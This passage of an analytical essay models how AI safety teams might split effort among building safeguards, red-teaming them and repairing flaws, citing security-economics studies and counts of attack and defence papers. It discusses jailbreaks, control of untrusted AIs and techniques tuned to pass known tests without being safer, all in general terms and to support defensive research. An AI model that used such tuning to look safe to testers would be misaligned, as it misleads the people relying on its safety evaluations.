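
Repair can also be the slow step before a compromise. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race over software flaws in which the adversary must find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender must find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch. The success rates come from a language model playing a panel of five experts, so they are informed guesses. If both sides use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, those rates imply that the adversary has an exploit after about 7 weeks on average, while the defender ships a patch after about 10. Users take another 9 weeks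 to install it everywhere.

Landolt and colleagues found that the defender's losses depended most on the rates of writing and testing patches. This suggests that defenders are scarcer than attackers, though it doesn't compare the two directly. In their model, when both sides have an AI system that is better at finding flaws, the adversary's gains cancel part of the defender's benefit. A laboratory's own attackers report only to the laboratory, so adding another may be worth more than their result implies.

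### When the whole budget should go to prevention

A model of AI agents in finance reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, divide a fixed budget between detection and prevention. Detection means monitoring the agents and responding to trouble. Prevention means making a disastrous action impossible in advance, for example by putting a hard limit on the trades an agent can place. In their worked example, a defender who spends a share x of the budget on detection faces a total risk of

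e^(−x) + λ(1 + x)e^(−2(1 − x))

where λ is the adversary's capability. The first term is ordinary harm, which detection reduces. The second is catastrophic harm, which only prevention reduces. Prevention has a double effect there (the 2 in the exponent), because it removes the opportunity for an attack and also makes the target less attractive. The factor 1 + x is there because Nagaraj and Lee assume that detection pushes adversaries towards attacks that nobody can detect.

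At x = 0, the slope of this function is −1 + 3λe^(−2), which is positive when λ exceeds e²/3, or about 2.46. Because the function is convex, any spending on detection then raises the total risk, so the whole budget should go to prevention. For an adversary whose capability λ is one and a half times this threshold, the risk is 1.50 with no detection and 2.65 with an even split.

As the threat worsens, Majumdar and Chavan's model of cheap attacks puts all the extra money into response, while Nagaraj and Lee's model of a capable adversary puts the entire budget into prevention. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about harm. In Majumdar and Chavan's game, harm builds up until someone repairs the flaw, so doubling the speed of repair at least halves the harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the catastrophic harm is complete as soon as it happens, so even a fast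 response comes too late.

The assumption that detection diverts adversaries matters less. Without it, the threshold is e²/2, or about 3.69, so a defender facing a capable enough adversary still moves the whole budget to prevention. Doubling the budget has a larger effect, raising the original threshold from 2.46 to about 18.2, because the defender can then fund both strong prevention and some detection. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration too, so the thresholds aren't evidence about any real system.

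For AI safety, the choice between the models depends on the harm that a technique is meant to prevent. If a jailbreak lets people generate spam, fixing it in a day instead of a month prevents most of the damage. But if it gives someone a working method for making a chemical weapon, that person still has the method after the jailbreak is fixed. Researchers should therefore work on the second kind of flaw before release, when attackers can find it and builders can remove the dangerous ability altogether.

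### Learning from attacks as they come

A defender can decide what to protect by anticipating attacks (proactive defence) or by responding to those that happen (reactive defence). *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) shows that a reactive defender can do almost as well as the best fixed plan, although security managers usually regard reactive defence as inferior.

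Their model represents a system as a network of routes that an adversary can take. In each round, the defender divides a budget B among the routes, and every unit spent on a route makes it more expensive to use. The adversary sees the division and attacks. The defender then learns which routes the attack used and gradually moves money to them from the others. The defender starts with no knowledge of the routes or of what the adversary wants.

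Barth and colleagues compare this defender with one who knew the whole system from the start but had to choose a single division of the budget and keep it. After T attacks on a system with E routes, the reactive defender's disadvantage, measured by the adversary's average profit per attack, is at most

B√(ln E/2T) + B(ln E + s)/T

where s is an average measure of how easy the routes are to defend. With ten routes and s = 1, this is 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and less than 4% after 1,000. The reactive defender can also do much better than a planner who misjudges the adversary. If one of ten similar targets is valuable and the planner doesn't know which, an even division puts only a tenth of the budget where it is needed.

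The result requires that no single attack be catastrophic, because the defender must survive many attacks to learn. It also requires the budget to be liquid, meaning the defender can move it between routes without a penalty.

AI safety meets the first condition only in part. Most jailbreaks do limited harm, and a company can survive hundreds of them. But helping someone make a chemical weapon could be catastrophic, as could any failure that leaves people unable to correct the system afterwards. Barth and colleagues point out that after a catastrophic attack there is no next round in which to use the lesson. A single jailbreak can also be very expensive for the company even if the harm is uncertain, as the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

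How quickly the budget can be reallocated depends on the role. Defenders can drop one flaw and start on another within a day, and a laboratory can shift computing power from one filter to another almost as quickly. Retraining people for another speciality is slower, and a builder can't produce a new technique in the week after an attack reveals the need for it. It therefore makes sense for defenders to spend much of their time responding to recent attacks, while builders need a plan that doesn't change with every incident.

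The model also requires the defender to see each attack. A company that runs its own chatbot can look for misuse in its records, though it will miss some. It has no such records for a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. And if an audit wrongly passes a dangerous model, the mistake may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

### Testing as a way to learn where to defend

A laboratory can get much of the same information without waiting for adversaries by paying people to attack its own systems. The security industry calls this penetration testing, and Rainer Böhme and Márk Félegyházi modelled it in *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (2010). In their model, a system is only as secure as its weakest point, and the defender is unsure where that is. Tests cost money but reduce this uncertainty. They prove that a defender who has started testing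 should continue until the system reaches a secure state, and their analysis suggests that testing almost always increases the protection bought per dollar.

Suppose a safeguard has ten suspected weak points, only one of which is real, and each costs 10 to repair. Repairing all ten costs 100. Testing first costs 10 plus the price of the test, so the test is worth buying if it costs less than 90, unless waiting for an adversary to reveal the flaw would be cheaper. If eight of the ten are real, testing saves two repairs and is worth at most 20. Attackers are therefore most useful when defenders suspect many flaws but few are real. When defenders already know of more real flaws than they can repair, finding another helps little unless it is more serious than those awaiting repair.

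This also qualifies the comparison with reactive defence. Barth and colleagues' guarantee holds for any sequence of attacks, including one staged by a laboratory's own attackers. But the defender then learns to resist those attackers, which helps against real adversaries only to the extent that the two are alike.

### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Finding and repairing a flaw protects people only if an adversary would otherwise have used it. This is likely when a system has few flaws, because researchers and adversaries will often find the same ones. But if there are very many, researchers may find thousands and still miss the ones an adversary will find.

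Ross Anderson gave the classic illustration in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An adversary who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours a year will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the adversary's bug is only 1%. At a 1% chance per year of finding each bug, the coverage bound implies that the defender would need about 1,700 years to be 95% confident of having found them all.

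Anderson assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. If 1,000 of the million bugs were instead a thousand times easier to find than the rest, they would account for about half of what the adversary finds, and the defender would almost certainly have found them first. The chance that the defender has already found the adversary's next bug would rise from 1% to about 50%. Attackers can therefore be useful even in a system with far too many flaws to find, if they search where adversaries are likely to look.

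In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla examined vulnerability records and doubted that searching for flaws was worthwhile. Landolt and colleagues report that he found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software substantially better. Barth and colleagues cite his observation that people find flaws in a given piece of software at a roughly constant rate, whereas flaws should become harder to find if the supply is shrinking. Disclosure also lets adversaries use a flaw against anyone who hasn't yet installed the patch.

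Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence of depletion in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been in the code since the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent. The decline was statistically significant but slow, since the first half of the flaws took more than two and a half years to find. Nobody recorded how long people spent searching, so part of the decline could reflect a loss of interest in old code.

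The two studies don't necessarily conflict. OpenBSD's developers put unusual effort into security, and flaws should run out sooner where people search harder and add fewer new ones. A decline in reports may also mean only that one search method has found most of what it can. According to Landolt and colleagues, Mozilla reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with the previous model. Those flaws were already in the code, but earlier tools had little chance of finding them.

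Depleting flaws also takes time, and AI safeguards may be replaced too soon. At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged since the study's start, so most old repairs were still useful. Suppose testers have a 2% chance per week of finding each flaw in an AI safeguard, and defenders repair it at once. Over two years, testing and repair remove about 58% of the time during which adversaries could have used the flaws. If the laboratory replaces the safeguard after six months and the new one has fresh flaws, they remove only about 21%. Builders can therefore make attackers and defenders more productive by designing safeguards that carry over from one model to the next.

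## How feedback changes the best split

Attackers' findings can help builders as well as defenders, but each of the models above leaves out at least one role. The two worked examples below divide 60 researchers among all three roles. Their numbers are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of real researchers' productivity. The direction in which people should move between roles matters more than the exact splits.

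### When one role can partly replace another

Suppose that b builders, a attackers and d defenders together produce a result worth

V = b^0.5 × a^0.2 × d^0.3

In this flexible model, 1% more builders raise the value by about 0.5%, 1% more attackers by about 0.2% and 1% more defenders by about 0.3%. Extra people in one role can partly make up for a shortage in another, but the value is zero if any role is empty. The marginal products are 0.5V/b for builders, 0.2V/a for attackers and 0.3V/d for defenders. The best split makes these equal, which requires builders, attackers and defenders in the ratio 5 : 2 : 3, or 30 builders, 12 attackers and 18 defenders.

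Now suppose that builders learn from attackers' findings, and that this multiplies the work each builder does by a^0.4. With 12 attackers, a builder does 2.7 times as much. The value becomes

V = (b × a^0.4)^0.5 × a^0.2 × d^0.3 = b^0.5 × a^0.4 × d^0.3

The best split is now 25 builders, 20 attackers and 15 defenders, a ratio of 5:4:3. Attackers grow from a fifth of the pool to a third because each now also makes every builder more productive. If attackers' findings helped defenders by the same factor instead of builders, the best split would be about 27 builders, 17 attackers and 16 defenders. The shift is smaller because defenders' work has a smaller exponent than builders' work in this formula.

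A manager who kept the old split after feedback began would lose only about 6% of the value available:

| Builders / attackers / defenders | Share of the best possible value |
|---|---|
| 25 / 20 / 15 | 100% |
| 20 / 20 / 20 | 98% |
| 30 / 12 / 18 | 94% |
| 34 / 6 / 20 | 79% |
| 37 / 1 / 22 | 41% |

A team with 13 to 28 attackers achieves at least 95% of the best value, provided the manager divides everyone else between building and defending in a 5:3 ratio. The serious mistake is to leave a role nearly empty. For example, a team with only one attacker loses more than half the value.

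Flat optima like this are common in economics. Pannell (2006), in *Flat-earth economics*, gives the example of lime on acidic soils in Western Australia. The most profitable rate is 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes earns within 5% of the maximum, and far more than using no lime. Pannell advises finding where the flat stretch lies and how wide it is, then choosing within it on other grounds. For a research manager, those might include what people are good at and want to do.

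In this model, feedback adds much more value than the restaffing that follows it. Feedback raises the value by 64% at the old split, and moving people to the new best split adds another 6%. The 64% depends heavily on the assumed multiplier. Even so, a laboratory whose attackers' reports never reach its builders should probably fix that before reassigning anyone.

### When every flaw needs a repair

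The flexible model lets a laboratory trade attackers for defenders, which may be unrealistic if the laboratory won't use a technique until every known flaw is gone. Suppose instead that the team has to find and repair every flaw. Each builder makes one technique per period, with an average of 1.5 flaws. An attacker finds three flaws per period and a defender repairs one. Then b builders create 1.5b flaws per period, which take 0.5b attackers to find and 1.5b defenders to repair. The team has 3b people in total, so 60 researchers divide into 20 builders, 10 attackers and 30 defenders.

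Changing one assumption at a time gives these splits, where fractions stand for people who divide their time:

| Case | Builders | Attackers | Defenders | Finished techniques per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Feedback halves the flaws in new techniques | 30 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| Feedback doubles each builder's output | 12 | 12 | 36 | 24 |
| Each repair closes three related flaws | 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
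| Automation makes attackers ten times as productive | 23.5 | 1.2 | 35.3 | 23.5 |

Feedback raises the best share of attackers when it makes other people more productive. If attackers' findings keep builders away from dead ends, so that each builder finishes two techniques instead of one, there is more to attack and the best share of attackers rises from 17% to 20%. But if builders learn from the findings to avoid flaws, there is less to find and the share falls to 12.5%. The same report can have both effects, so a manager needs to know whether builders are using it to work faster or to make fewer mistakes.

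Prevention can also become less effective if it leads a manager to cut the number of attackers. The flaws halve only if builders keep learning from attackers, and 7.5 attackers finding 22.5 flaws per period may teach them less than ten attackers finding 30. A manager should therefore reduce the number of attackers gradually and check whether new techniques start to get worse.

The case where each repair closes three related flaws assumes that attackers still have to find all three, perhaps because nobody knows in advance that one repair will cover the others. If finding one flaw is enough to get all three repaired, the best split becomes 36 builders, 6 attackers and 18 defenders. Broader repairs can therefore raise or lower the attackers' share, depending on how much checking is still needed.

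A similar reversal occurs in the defender-adversary game described earlier. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the defender is paying for both discovery and repair but isn't deterring attacks, cheaper repair leads it to buy more repair and less discovery. In their numerical example, if the price of discovery is 1.5 and the price of repair falls from 3 to 2, the best repair rate rises from 1.33 to 1.63 and the best discovery rate falls from 1.33 to 1.09. The chance of compromise stays at one third, but compromises end sooner. In this game, discovery and repair partly replace each other because both make an attack less profitable. In the fixed-proportions model, every flaw needs both, so saving labour on repair frees people to build more techniques and attack them.

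Automation also has different effects in the two models. If attackers become ten times as productive, the fixed-proportions team needs only about one, who can find all the flaws that 35 defenders can repair. In the flexible model without feedback, the same change raises the value by 58% but leaves the best split at 30, 12 and 18, because a constant multiplier doesn't change the ratio of the exponents. Better attack tools are therefore not enough reason to cut the number of attackers, because it also matters whether the rest of the team can use the extra findings.

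Departing from the best split reduces output much more when proportions are fixed. If feedback halves the flaws and nobody changes roles, 20 builders still finish 20 techniques, a third fewer than the best split would produce. In the original team, moving one attacker to defending cuts output by 10%, compared with about 0.1% in the flexible model. Real teams probably fall between the two models, since a laboratory can leave minor flaws open for a while and an idle defender can often help with attacks.

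Joglekar and Ford (2002), in *Product Development Resource Allocation with Foresight*, study a similar problem in engineering projects. Their model divides a fixed workforce among doing the work for the first time, checking it and redoing whatever fails the check, which correspond roughly to building, attacking and defending. When equal amounts of work are waiting for each activity, a manager who looks only at the queues gives each activity a third of the people. Joglekar and Ford use control theory to derive a rule that also allows for the work each activity will create for the others:

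| Chance that checked work needs redoing | First completion | Checking | Redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 64% | 9% | 36% | 55% |

In both rows, people move away from first completion. But as the work gets worse, the extra people go to redoing it, and the share of people checking it falls slightly. Poor techniques may similarly require more defenders before they require more attackers. The analogy is imperfect because Joglekar and Ford want to finish a fixed amount of work quickly and assume that checkers notice every fault.

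### Findings that arrive late

Builders respond to findings more slowly than defenders and may only be able to use them in their next technique. A manager who expects feedback to halve the flaws might move at once to 30 builders, 7.5 attackers and 22.5 defenders. If builders take four periods to absorb the lessons, they will meanwhile create 45 flaws per period while attackers find only 22.5. By the time the feedback works, 90 flaws will have accumulated, and the new team will have only enough capacity for new flaws, so the backlog will never shrink. It would be better to keep the old split until new techniques have fewer flaws.

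In the flexible model, delayed feedback reduces the best number of attackers. If feedback starts to help builders halfway through a project, and the manager has to choose one split for the whole project, the best split is about 27 builders, 17 attackers and 16 defenders. This falls between the best splits with and without feedback. If the project ends before builders can use any findings, the best number of attackers is 12 again.

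Delay also makes it hard to find the best split by trial and error. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman simulated a manager who divides a fixed resource among three activities in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*. The payoff formula has the same form as the flexible model, with exponents of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A random split earns 74.5% of the maximum on average. The simulations tested four ways of learning, from repeating whatever had worked to estimating the formula by regression. Without delays, all four came close to the best split.

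They then delayed the effect of the most important activity while the manager still believed it was immediate. As the delay grew towards 16 periods, all four methods eventually did worse on average than a random split left unchanged. Many of the simulated managers stopped searching after settling on a poor split. In a wider set of 3,000 simulations, each additional period of error about the delay lowered the payoff by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points of the maximum, depending on the method. The damage comes mainly from misjudging the delay. In the later journal version by Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, managers reliably found the best split with every method when they assessed the delay correctly.

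People make related mistakes. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports two experiments with a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both general participants and experienced managers towards strategies with quick returns. The managers also trusted their initial beliefs more, and did worse than the general participants when those beliefs didn't fit the task.

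If this carries over to AI safety, managers will tend to put too many people on repair. A patch produces a visible result within days, while the benefit of better design appears only in the next technique, where managers may credit it to other changes. They can partly correct for this by deciding in advance when a change of split should show results and not judging it before then.

Reacting to every change in workload can also be a mistake. Lee, Ford and Joglekar (2004) simulated construction projects in *Effects of Resource Allocation Policies on Project Durations*, varying how long managers took to move people between activities (the adjustment time). The best adjustment time ranged from 10 to 40 days, depending on conditions. When half of the checked work needed redoing, a project took 58.75 days with an adjustment time of 10 days and 61.25 days with an adjustment time of 5. This 4% difference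 is small, but it suggests there is little to gain from reassigning people each week to whichever queue is longest.

Planning ahead doesn't always solve the problem either. Joglekar and Ford's rule shortened the project from 55 weeks to 44 when 25% of checked work needed redoing and all the work was available from the start. When work became available in stages, the rule made almost no difference with the same 25% redone, and with 64% redone it lengthened the project from 581 weeks to 678. The rule accounted for the consequences of work already in the queues but not for work that had yet to arrive. A plan for an AI safety team could fail in the same way if it leaves out techniques that builders haven't started.

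### Findings too specific to generalise

A builder can't learn much from a report that a particular sentence gets past a filter. Suppose that only a few findings contain a general lesson, so that feedback prevents 10% of new flaws instead of half. In the fixed-proportions model, the best split is then about 21 builders, 10 attackers and 29 defenders, almost the same as without feedback. If builders spend more than a sixth of their time reading reports, the team finishes fewer techniques than it would if they ignored the findings.

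Attackers can make their reports more useful by investigating why an attack works. Majumdar and Chavan recommend recording the input and its context, the system's response, the versions of the system and its defenses, and the rule the response broke. A defender can use this record to reproduce the failure and test a repair. A builder needs more, such as evidence that twenty attacks depend on the same weakness. Finding that evidence takes time away from looking for new attacks, so an attacker who reports fewer flaws may contribute more to the team.

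Majumdar and Chavan call for long-term studies of whether repairs in deployed systems generalise and how often later updates bring old failures back. Until a laboratory has such evidence about its own work, it has little basis for assuming that feedback will halve its flaws.

### Builders who fit their technique to the attackers

Feedback can also improve a technique's test results without making it safer. If builders know which attacks their colleagues will try, they can design a technique that stops those attacks but fails against others. The attackers then find fewer flaws, just as they would if the builders had prevented them. If a manager responds by cutting the number of attackers, the remaining flaws become harder to discover.

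A model of academic peer review explains why builders might do this even if nobody intends to deceive. In You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, a researcher divides one unit of effort between work that would survive careful checking, e, and work that only looks good on cheap tests, 1 − e. The researcher chooses e to maximise

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

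where f(e) is the reward for sound work, q is the chance of a careful check and γ is the reward for looking good when nobody checks carefully. You and colleagues assume that q equals the number of claims the community can check divided by the number it receives, up to a maximum of 1. If (1 − q)γ is at least as large as f′(0), the reward for the first bit of sound work, the researcher does best to put no effort into sound work at all.

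To apply this to safety techniques, suppose for illustration that f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 2.5. If builders produce 100 techniques a year and attackers can thoroughly examine 60, q is 0.6 and builders put half their effort into real safety. If builders double their output and the number of attackers stays the same, q falls to 0.3 and builders put an eighth of their effort into real safety. At q = 0.2, they put none into it. Attackers therefore influence even the techniques they never examine, because builders don't know in advance which ones those will be. Neither worked example for 60 researchers includes this effect, so both may understate the value of attackers.

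The size of the effect depends on how builders are rewarded. The researcher in You et al. cares only about the reward, while a laboratory's builders may also face the consequences if their technique fails, so they may feel less pressure to look good on tests. They can still accidentally fit a technique to familiar attacks.

One safeguard is to keep some attackers away from the builders until a technique is finished. In the flexible model with 20 attackers, if five test techniques as usual but don't share their findings with builders, the multiplier on builders' work falls from 20^0.4 to 15^0.4, and the total value falls by about 6%. The laboratory gets a test that its builders couldn't prepare for, which seems worth the loss when a wrong decision to release could do serious harm. But once builders have seen the separate group's findings, the group can't provide the same kind of test again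 unless it changes its methods.

### Attacking early or late

An early attack can save builders from finishing a bad idea, while a late one tests the version that people will use. Suppose a technique takes ten weeks to build and half of all ideas have a fatal flaw that can't be fixed. A late attack takes two weeks and always finds such a flaw. If the team attacks only at the end, it spends 12 weeks on each idea and, since half of the ideas fail, an average of 24 weeks for each sound technique.

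Suppose the team adds a one-week attack after the first two weeks of building, and it catches 60% of the fatal flaws. Every idea takes three weeks up to that point, and the 70% that survive take another ten. The average falls to ten weeks per idea and 20 per sound technique, one sixth less than before. Attacking rises from 17% of the work to 24%, so the team needs a larger share of attackers even though it does less work in total.

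The early attack is worthwhile in this example only if more than one idea in six has a fatal flaw. It can also wrongly reject sound ideas, since a rough prototype may fail for reasons its builders would have fixed anyway. If half the ideas are fatally flawed, the early attack is no longer worthwhile when it rejects more than about 29% of the sound ones. Attackers at this stage should therefore look for reasons the principle behind an idea can't work, and leave ordinary faults for later.

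The early attack can't replace the late one, because two in seven of the ideas that survive it still have a fatal flaw, and builders may introduce other flaws while they finish the work. But early findings can reduce the effort the late attack takes. *Using Early Quality Assurance Metrics to Focus Testing Activities* (2013) describes two software case studies in which developers used early inspection results to decide where to focus later tests. This cut testing effort by up to 34% at a comparable level of quality, though the reduction depended on their assumptions about how inspection results related to later faults. A 34% reduction in the late attack would lower the attackers' share in the example from 24% to about 20%.

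Adversaries may look in places the early attackers didn't, so using early findings to narrow the late attack is riskier for a safeguard than for ordinary software. If a laboratory keeps some attackers apart from its builders, it makes sense to use those attackers for the late attack and let them choose their own targets.

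## Counts of papers and people

The worked examples above start from a known split, but nobody knows the present split for AI safety as a whole, so people estimate it by counting publications or staff. The most direct count of attacks and defences comes from AI security, a neighbouring field that studies how adversaries can fool AI models, steal them or extract private data from them.

### Attack and defence papers in AI security

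Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards attacks too much and defences too little. Zhang took 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which review fairly mature research areas, and labelled the works they cite. Zhang labelled a work an attack paper if it mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way of exploiting a weakness, and a defence paper if it mainly aimed to prevent, detect, reduce or certify against such weaknesses. Zhang chose labels from the title and the review's description of the work, and read the abstract if the label was still unclear. Zhang left out surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers with no dominant side, and doesn't report how often two people would have chosen the same label.

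After removing duplicates, Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was much higher at security venues (189 to 90, or 2.10) than at AI venues (332 to 297, or 1.12). Each of the four main security conferences published about 2 to 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper. The large general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) all published slightly more defences than attacks, but computer vision conferences published so many more attacks than defences that AI venues as a group also published more attacks.

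Zhang suggests that the two communities have different publication norms. The choice of reviews could also explain much of the difference. One of the 16 reviews covers certified robustness, mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input can't change a model's answer. It cites 162 defence papers, almost a third of the defence papers in the collection. If all 162 had appeared at AI venues, leaving them out would raise the ratio there from 1.12 to about 2.5, higher than at security venues.

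### How much the ratio depends on the reviews

Zhang also lists the counts for each review before the removal of duplicates, which makes it possible to see how much a single review matters:

| Reviews included | Attack papers | Defence papers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
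| Without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| All 16, with the labels swapped in the review of anti-facial-recognition tools | 752 | 598 | 1.26 |

In a black-box attack, the attacker can query a model but can't see inside it. The last row is there because Zhang labels tools for evading facial recognition as attacks, although people use them to protect their privacy. The ratio for all 16 reviews is higher here than in the main result because the reviews overlap more in the attacks they cite, with repeats making up about 18% of the attack entries and 8% of the defence entries.

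The counts are better evidence that attack papers outnumber defence papers than of how large the gap is. Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 reviews cite more attack papers than defence papers, but the published counts show 12. The median review cites about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper.

Zhang counted papers in a further set of ordinary surveys. The ratio of attacks to defences averaged 2.15 across the 15 surveys for which Zhang calculated it. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, because a survey with twice as many attacks as defences scores 2 and one with the reverse scores 0.5, so the two average 1.25 instead of 1. The 15 surveys together have 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68. Zhang's table also lists a survey of machine unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a trained model) with 14 attacks and 68 defences, but gives no ratio for it. Including it lowers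 the average to 2.03 and the combined ratio to 1.45.

Whether a review cites more attacks or more defences can depend on its subject. Four of the surveys cover membership inference, in which an adversary works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One general survey cites 64 attacks and 35 defences, while one about defences cites 17 attacks and 54 defences. In the reviews and surveys on large language models, the number of attack papers per defence paper ranges from 0.6, in a review of safeguards against jailbreaks, to 5.4, in a review of membership inference. Zhang's ratios therefore depend partly on which subjects people have chosen to review.

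### Why attacks are easier to publish

According to Zhang, an attack paper needs only one success, perhaps against one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against adversaries who adapt to it, without making the system slow or useless. Suppose any attack has a 10% chance of beating any defence, independently of the others. A researcher who tries one attack on ten defences then has a 65% chance of at least one publishable success, while a defence that faces ten attacks has a 35% chance of surviving them all.

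Attackers have other advantages. Every new model gives them a new target and another chance to earn credit for being first. They can also choose easy conditions for their attacks. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, and some attacks reconstruct the private data from the updates the devices send. Zhang cites a review by Carletti and colleagues showing that these attacks often work best when each update comes from a single training example, an unusually easy case for the attacker.

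Defences can cost far more to develop than attacks. Researchers can copy some neural networks by using off-the-shelf equipment to take physical measurements of the chips that run them, but preventing this may require new hardware. A defence against one risk can also weaken protection against another, so its designers have more to check. A defence's reputation suffers if someone later breaks it, whereas an attack paper can keep its standing after the flaw is fixed.

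These explanations are plausible, but Zhang doesn't test them directly. Comparing acceptance rates for attack and defence submissions would help to distinguish reviewer bias from the simpler possibility that researchers submit more attack papers because they take less time to write.

The stricter standard for defences is also justified, because people who rely on a safeguard need it to stop whatever an adversary tries, and many published defences have failed when other teams tested them. Accepting weaker defence papers would improve the ratio of defence to attack papers without making anyone safer. It would be better to hold attack papers to a higher standard, for example by requiring realistic conditions.

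### Whether the field needs more defence papers

Zhang considers the objection that researchers must understand threats before they can defend against them, so a young field should produce mostly attacks. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought. Zhang cites a review in which Du and colleagues found some attacks on federated learning less threatening than earlier papers had claimed.

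Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years mapping several areas, including adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. If the imbalance belonged to an early stage, the gap should have narrowed as the field matured, but it appeared around 2016 and widened between 2017 and 2022. It narrowed after that, though Zhang warns that reviews are slow to cite recent work. Zhang measures the gap in papers per year, which weakens this argument because the gap can widen while the balance stays the same. If a field publishes 124 attacks and 100 defences and then grows tenfold in the same proportions, the gap rises from 24 papers to 240. New kinds of AI system also bring new threats, so the mapping may never be finished.

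Another objection is that good defences already exist but are too slow, expensive or awkward to use. In that case, the field needs people to put those defences into practice more than it needs new defences. Zhang partly accepts this, and extends the recommendation to deployment engineering, maintenance and hardening systems in response to what red teams find.

The objection matters for the three-way split because maintenance and hardening are defending, whereas many of the papers Zhang labels as defences propose new techniques, which is building. The reviews of certified robustness and differential privacy (adding noise so that results reveal little about any one person) account for 193 of the 563 defence entries, and most of those papers probably belong under building. The ratio of 1.24 therefore compares attackers with builders and defenders combined, and a field could have many builders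 and very few defenders without Zhang's count showing it.

The attack label also covers work that doesn't attack a safety technique. Someone who fools an ordinary image classifier, for example, has found a weakness in an AI system but hasn't tested any method of making it safe. Attacks on safety techniques may therefore be a much smaller share of the literature than Zhang's figures suggest.

### Classifications of AI safety papers

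As Zhang acknowledges, the reviews may not fully cover safety and alignment. Other researchers have classified papers in those areas by subject, not by role. For example, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts 131 papers on adversarial training, in which researchers generate attacks and train a model to resist them. Such work can involve attacking (generating the attacks), defending (retraining an existing model to fix its flaws) or building (inventing a better training method), so someone would have to read the papers to sort them by role.

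A much larger study has the same problem. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten major venues between 2020 and 2025, but it classifies safety research by subdomain, method and kind of evidence instead of by role.

Company papers are also hard to sort into attacking, defending and building. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Testing can mean attacking, as when researchers try to break a safeguard, but it can also mean measuring how much chemistry a model knows.

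A count of papers can also miss a whole line of work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a report by the think tank IAPS, covers research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. IAPS sorted 80 papers into nine approaches. None of the papers was about controlling untrusted AIs, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it acts against its developer's intentions. By November 2025, all three companies were among the organisations working on control, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which lists 22 outputs on the subject. The companies may have started this work after July 2024, or done it earlier without publishing.

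Counting attack papers would also underestimate attacking if builders did a lot of it in their own papers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which one researcher coded ten alignment papers. Only the four papers about red teaming or robustness used adversarial testing, and none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is so small that, even if it were random, as many as a quarter of all such papers could cite an outside check. Anthropic's first paper on Constitutional Classifiers shows that builders sometimes attack their own work extensively.

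### From papers to people

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers may differ from the ratio of people working on each. If a defence paper takes more than 1.24 times as much work as an attack paper, the defence papers in Zhang's collection took more work in total than the attack papers. This seems likely, because reviewers expect much more of a defence. Companies also have little reason to publish how they protect their products, while outside attackers usually want to publish what they find.

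Counting papers can give a very different ratio of attackers to defenders than counting people. Arb Research estimates that at least 100 full-time staff work on red teaming and at least 100 on safeguards that run alongside a deployed model, such as classifiers and monitors. But it lists 57 outputs for red teaming and only 6 for safeguards, a ratio of more than nine to one. The staff estimates give no sign of such a gap, though the comparison is rough because both estimates are minimums, the lists of outputs are incomplete and a few outputs appear twice.

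Even an accurate count of people wouldn't show whether the split was a good one, because that also depends on whether builders learn from attackers' findings. Attack papers make up 55% of Zhang's collection. If 55% of the 60 researchers in the flexible model above were attackers, and the manager divided the rest between building and defending in a 5:3 ratio, the team would achieve about 89% of the best possible value when builders learn from the findings and 77% when they don't.

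### Headcounts in AI safety

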